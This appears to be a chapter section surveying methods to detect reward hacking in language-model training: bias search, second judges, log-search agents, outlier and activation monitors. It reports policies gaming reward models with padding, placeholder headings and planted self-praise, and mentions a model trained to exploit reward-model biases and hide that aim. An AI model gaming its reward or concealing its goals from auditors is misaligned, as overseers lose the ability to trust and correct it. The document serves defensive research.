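A language model can help look for unknown biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

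He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to make such proposals for a particular reward model:

1. The reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. The explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the higher score, such as restating the user's constraints.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
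4. The reward model scores the edited answers. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
5. The explainer trains on the proposals that passed and those that failed.

After this training, 38% to 48% of the explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Most proposals are still wrong or incomplete, so developers need to repeat the edits to filter them. They also have to train a separate explainer for each reward model.

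The method found six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, using 50 pairs of answers. One was a preference for answers that restate the user's context, a milder form of the copying in Kim and Seo's chatbot. Another was a preference for answers that go beyond the question, like the digression into immigration law. The other four were preferences for padding, polished wording, firm wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

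He and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model on examples in which the worse answer contained one of these features. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement came from additional training rather than from targeting the biases. On the test's off-topic answers, the model scored 47.4 before fine-tuning, 69.5 with ordinary data and 74.3 with the targeted examples.

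These benchmarks test the reward model without optimizing a policy against it, which could expose its remaining errors. The search for biases also starts from existing answers, so it can miss a bias that affects only outputs nobody has produced yet, such as answers that stop after the opener.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on examples it did not train on. Even a reward model with a very low error rate on those examples can make many errors during policy training, because training samples so many outputs. Training then reinforces the outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

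Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a policy gives 64 wrong answers to a hard question. If the errors are independent, the probability that the checker accepts at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

If the reward model accepts exactly one of the 64 answers to a question, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +7.9 and each of the other 63 about −0.13. Training on that question then makes the policy more likely to produce answers like the accepted one.

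Across 1,000 such questions, about 470 groups would contain a false positive. False positives do the most damage if they are systematic, for example if most of the wrongly accepted answers contain the same phrase. The checker's accuracy doesn't show whether its false positives are systematic.

The calculation also depends on how the errors are distributed. A checker could accept every answer to 1% of the questions and make no mistakes on the rest. Its error rate would still be 1%, but it would do little direct damage, because when every answer to a question gets the same reward, each answer has an advantage of zero.

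Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs show that a test before training can be misleading. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all criteria. Late in training, the whole panel rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly marked as met. The two percentages have different denominators, but the second is closer to what the policy is learning. That second rate also rose by about 25 percentage points during training for policies with 14 billion or 32 billion parameters.

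Testing the reward model on the policy's own outputs is therefore more informative than testing it on a fixed collection. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy takes the policy's average reward into account for a similar reason. But a test on the starting policy's outputs misses those that appear only later in training.

### During training: score the same outputs twice

A second, stronger judge can follow those changes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. They call GPT-4o mini's score the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6's the gold score.

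The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. Undeserved passes and undeserved failures can cancel out in the gap, but the overclaim fraction counts only undeserved passes.

In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

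A large gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking on its own, because one judge may just be stricter. In the invented scores below, the third column shows a judge that always scores 20 points lower than the training judge. The last column shows a judge whose score eventually falls.

| Stage of training | Training judge | Second judge, always stricter | Second judge, diverging |
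|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Late | 70 | 50 | 28 |

The most useful warning is a fall in the second judge's score while the training judge's score rises, because a fixed difference in strictness can't cause that. A widening gap is less conclusive. If the second judge always gave half the training judge's score, a rise in the training judge's score from 50 to 70 would widen the gap from 25 to 35 points, even though both scores showed the answers improving.

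Even a fall in the second judge's scores can be misleading if its errors depend on the policy's style. A judge biased against long answers will give lower scores as answers grow, whether or not they get worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the answers directly. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This supports the stronger judge's falling scores.

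Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so it was used only for periodic checks. When both judges use the same rubric, neither can penalise a fault that the rubric omits. The second judge therefore needs to grade some answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

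Δ = average of [ log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, rubric) ]

Here o is a sampled answer, and the log probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt.

Within each of four training runs, this gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the panel of stronger judges, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

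The signal doesn't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong, and it can't detect gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when grading without the rubric.

### Changing the rubric during training

After measuring the decline, Yang and colleagues tried to reduce it with Rubric Dropout. At each training step, this method drops a random selection of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a question, so the answers' rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns no reward at steps where that criterion is dropped.

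The table shows the peak gold score, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, and the overclaim fraction over the same steps. All figures are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Field and reward | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
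| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have given better policies than continuing to train with dropout, especially in science. In these runs, the periodic check was therefore more useful than the change to the reward, provided developers acted on it.

The method is weaker when criteria are similar. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. However, the largest gain came from the only comparison with two runs of each method, and it became a loss when the earlier run of each was compared instead.

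### Searching the training logs

Researchers can't easily test a monitoring method on ordinary training runs because they don't know when reward hacking began. CHERRL, the environment behind the planted-bias runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provides a reference date. Its reward is

r = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because the program records the two parts separately, the researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

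The onset is the first step at which the average bonus has passed a threshold and the planted habit appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. The estimated onset is the most common date across 12 combinations of thresholds, with the earliest and latest dates as a range.

They then built an agent to search the logs for the onset. It receives the questions, answers, training steps, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or any information about the bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that may be earning reward, counts how often the habit occurs, and narrows down when the habit began to spread. They compared it with a simpler monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

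| Planted bias | Actual onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, medical questions | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Words, medical questions | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical questions | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

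The specialised agent's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, mostly because of the format bias, which spread gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps running on the same language model. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run.

The agent was better at finding when a behaviour began than at explaining it. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, it reported that answers were getting longer, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". A developer relying on that diagnosis might have added a length penalty and left the bias in place. In an early trial with another language model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and reported that a behaviour began at step 631, when it had begun at step 116.

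The policy had learned a habit in all six runs, so the results don't give a false alarm rate. Each run had only one planted habit, and these habits leave visible marks in the text. The agent also searched complete logs, whereas a live monitor would have to detect a habit before it grew obvious.

The same runs may help predict which biases a policy will learn early. In the first 60 steps, the researchers measured whether answers with the rewarded feature were more or less likely than other answers to succeed at the task. Habits that occurred mostly in unsuccessful answers, such as self-praise, took the longest to spread. This pattern resembles the conditional advantage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

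### Looking for unusual internal representations

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for reward hacking inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector. It is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

They record the vectors of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, and calculate their average μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they usually vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is

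D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. If the original answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first direction but five standard deviations in the second.

If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² determines the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far from the mean. The detector flags an answer when this probability is below 1%. The share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, should stay near 1% if the answers have not changed.

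Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers. GPT-4 looked for common patterns of reward hacking, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the detector catches unfamiliar ones. A standard reward model's representations didn't show this difference, so developers can't simply add the detector to the reward model they already have.

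The distance measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is. A policy that learned a much better way of answering could also move far from its starting point, while one goblin metaphor in an otherwise normal answer might barely change the vector.

Other detectors use the policy's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates, while the policy is writing an answer, whether that answer exploits the reward. Such a detector has to keep working as the policy changes, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives some evidence that it can. Three directions in a model's activations, including one associated with shortcuts, barely moved during reinforcement learning on programming problems, even when the model could cheat.

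### After training: read, count and trace

Reading the highest-scoring outputs requires no special model and would quickly have revealed the copied questions and the numbers written on pictures. If a habit appears in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The reader must still recognise the example as part of a pattern, which is difficult when each output looks reasonable alone.

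Counting can reveal a recurring habit in a policy's outputs, as it did in OpenAI's audit of the goblin metaphors. Developers can trace the habit to its cause only if they have saved the outputs, the conditions that produced them and the score from each reward. If they keep only the total score, they can't tell which reward favoured the habit.

The CHERRL paper recommends a similar method for auditing training logs. The auditor should count how often a suspected habit appears at widely spaced steps, find where the count starts to rise, and read more closely around that point. A convincing case includes outputs from before the habit appeared, evidence that it then became more common, and later outputs in which it still earns a high reward.

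A model could also conceal what it has learned. In an auditing exercise, four teams investigated a language model that researchers had trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that aim. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model for testing audit methods. Such a model's answers about its own habits would be unreliable, so an audit needs evidence from its behaviour, training data or internal activations.

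### Shared blind spots and checks that become targets

Comparing the training judge with a second judge won't reveal mistakes they share. If both judges give credit for a confident but false claim, that claim adds nothing to the overclaim fraction. As the policy learns to make more such claims, the gap between the judges could shrink while the answers get worse.

Choosing judges from different model families reduces this risk. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that the models' values differed depending on which language model they were built from. Two reward models with the same base may therefore share biases even if their developers used different preference data. But using different bases doesn't guarantee different errors, since the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues'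 study made the same kinds of errors.

A second judge is also less independent if it measures the same thing as the first, as the search model that checked Kim and Seo's chatbot did. Occasional human judgements can test for errors that all the automatic judges share, though people have their own preferences for lists and attractive pictures.

A check becomes less informative once its result is part of the reward. If developers add the second judge's score to the reward, the policy can learn to score well with both judges, and their agreement no longer shows that the answers are good. Using the second judge only to choose when to stop training is much safer. In a 600-step run with a check every 20 steps, the second judge is used only to choose among about 30 versions of the policy, whereas the reward changes the policy at every step. The chosen version's score will still be slightly too favourable,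 so developers should confirm it on new questions.

Miao and colleagues use their distance as a training penalty as well as a detector:

r′ = r − γD

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With Llama 2 as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the version with this penalty won 28.2% of comparisons on helpfulness questions and lost 24.2%. On harmlessness questions, it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%. The penalty was useful, but a low distance is weaker evidence of good behaviour in a policy that earned reward for keeping it low.

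The same concern applies to activation monitors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) warns against training on their output because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. Its method uses the monitors only when the model is answering. Developers who train on one check can keep a second out of training and use it to test the result.

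### Which checks would have caught the seven failures

The table gives estimates of whether each check would have revealed one main failure from each case. A dash means the detector would have had no earlier normal outputs to compare with, because the game agents started by acting more or less at random.

| Failure | Change one feature | Second judge | Search of logs | Outlier detector | Read and count outputs |
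|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN's association of "jump" with moving left | Yes | Perhaps | No | – | No |
| Game agents rewarded for irrelevant footage | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Harm classifier that ignored context | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | – | Perhaps |
| Chatbot that copied the question | Yes | If it judged usefulness | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Chatbot that wrote only an opener | Yes | If it rejected openers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
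| Image generator that wrote the number | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Goblin metaphors | Only if the search was open-ended | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The first column benefits from hindsight, because the right edit is easy to design once the failure is known, such as replacing an answer with a copy of the question or writing "six" above eight turtles. But few developers would have thought to test a personality reward with the word "goblin". A search like RewardExplainer's might have found it, but only if enough of the answers it examined mentioned creatures.

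The second judge's value depends on what it grades. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both accepted most empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so using one to check the other might not have revealed the collapse to openers. A second vision-language model checking the image generator might also have relied on the written number. A much simpler program that counted the animals would have been a better check. A judge that graded one ChatGPT answer at a time would have had no reason to penalize a single mention of a goblin.

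Goyal and colleagues trained other agents without the language reward, and the comparison showed that LEARN's error had slowed learning. Reading outputs would not have revealed the error, because the agent still learned the task and its finished behaviour looked normal. Such a comparison can detect harm from a learned reward without anyone having to guess its cause, but it requires extra training runs and works only when the task has another measure of success.
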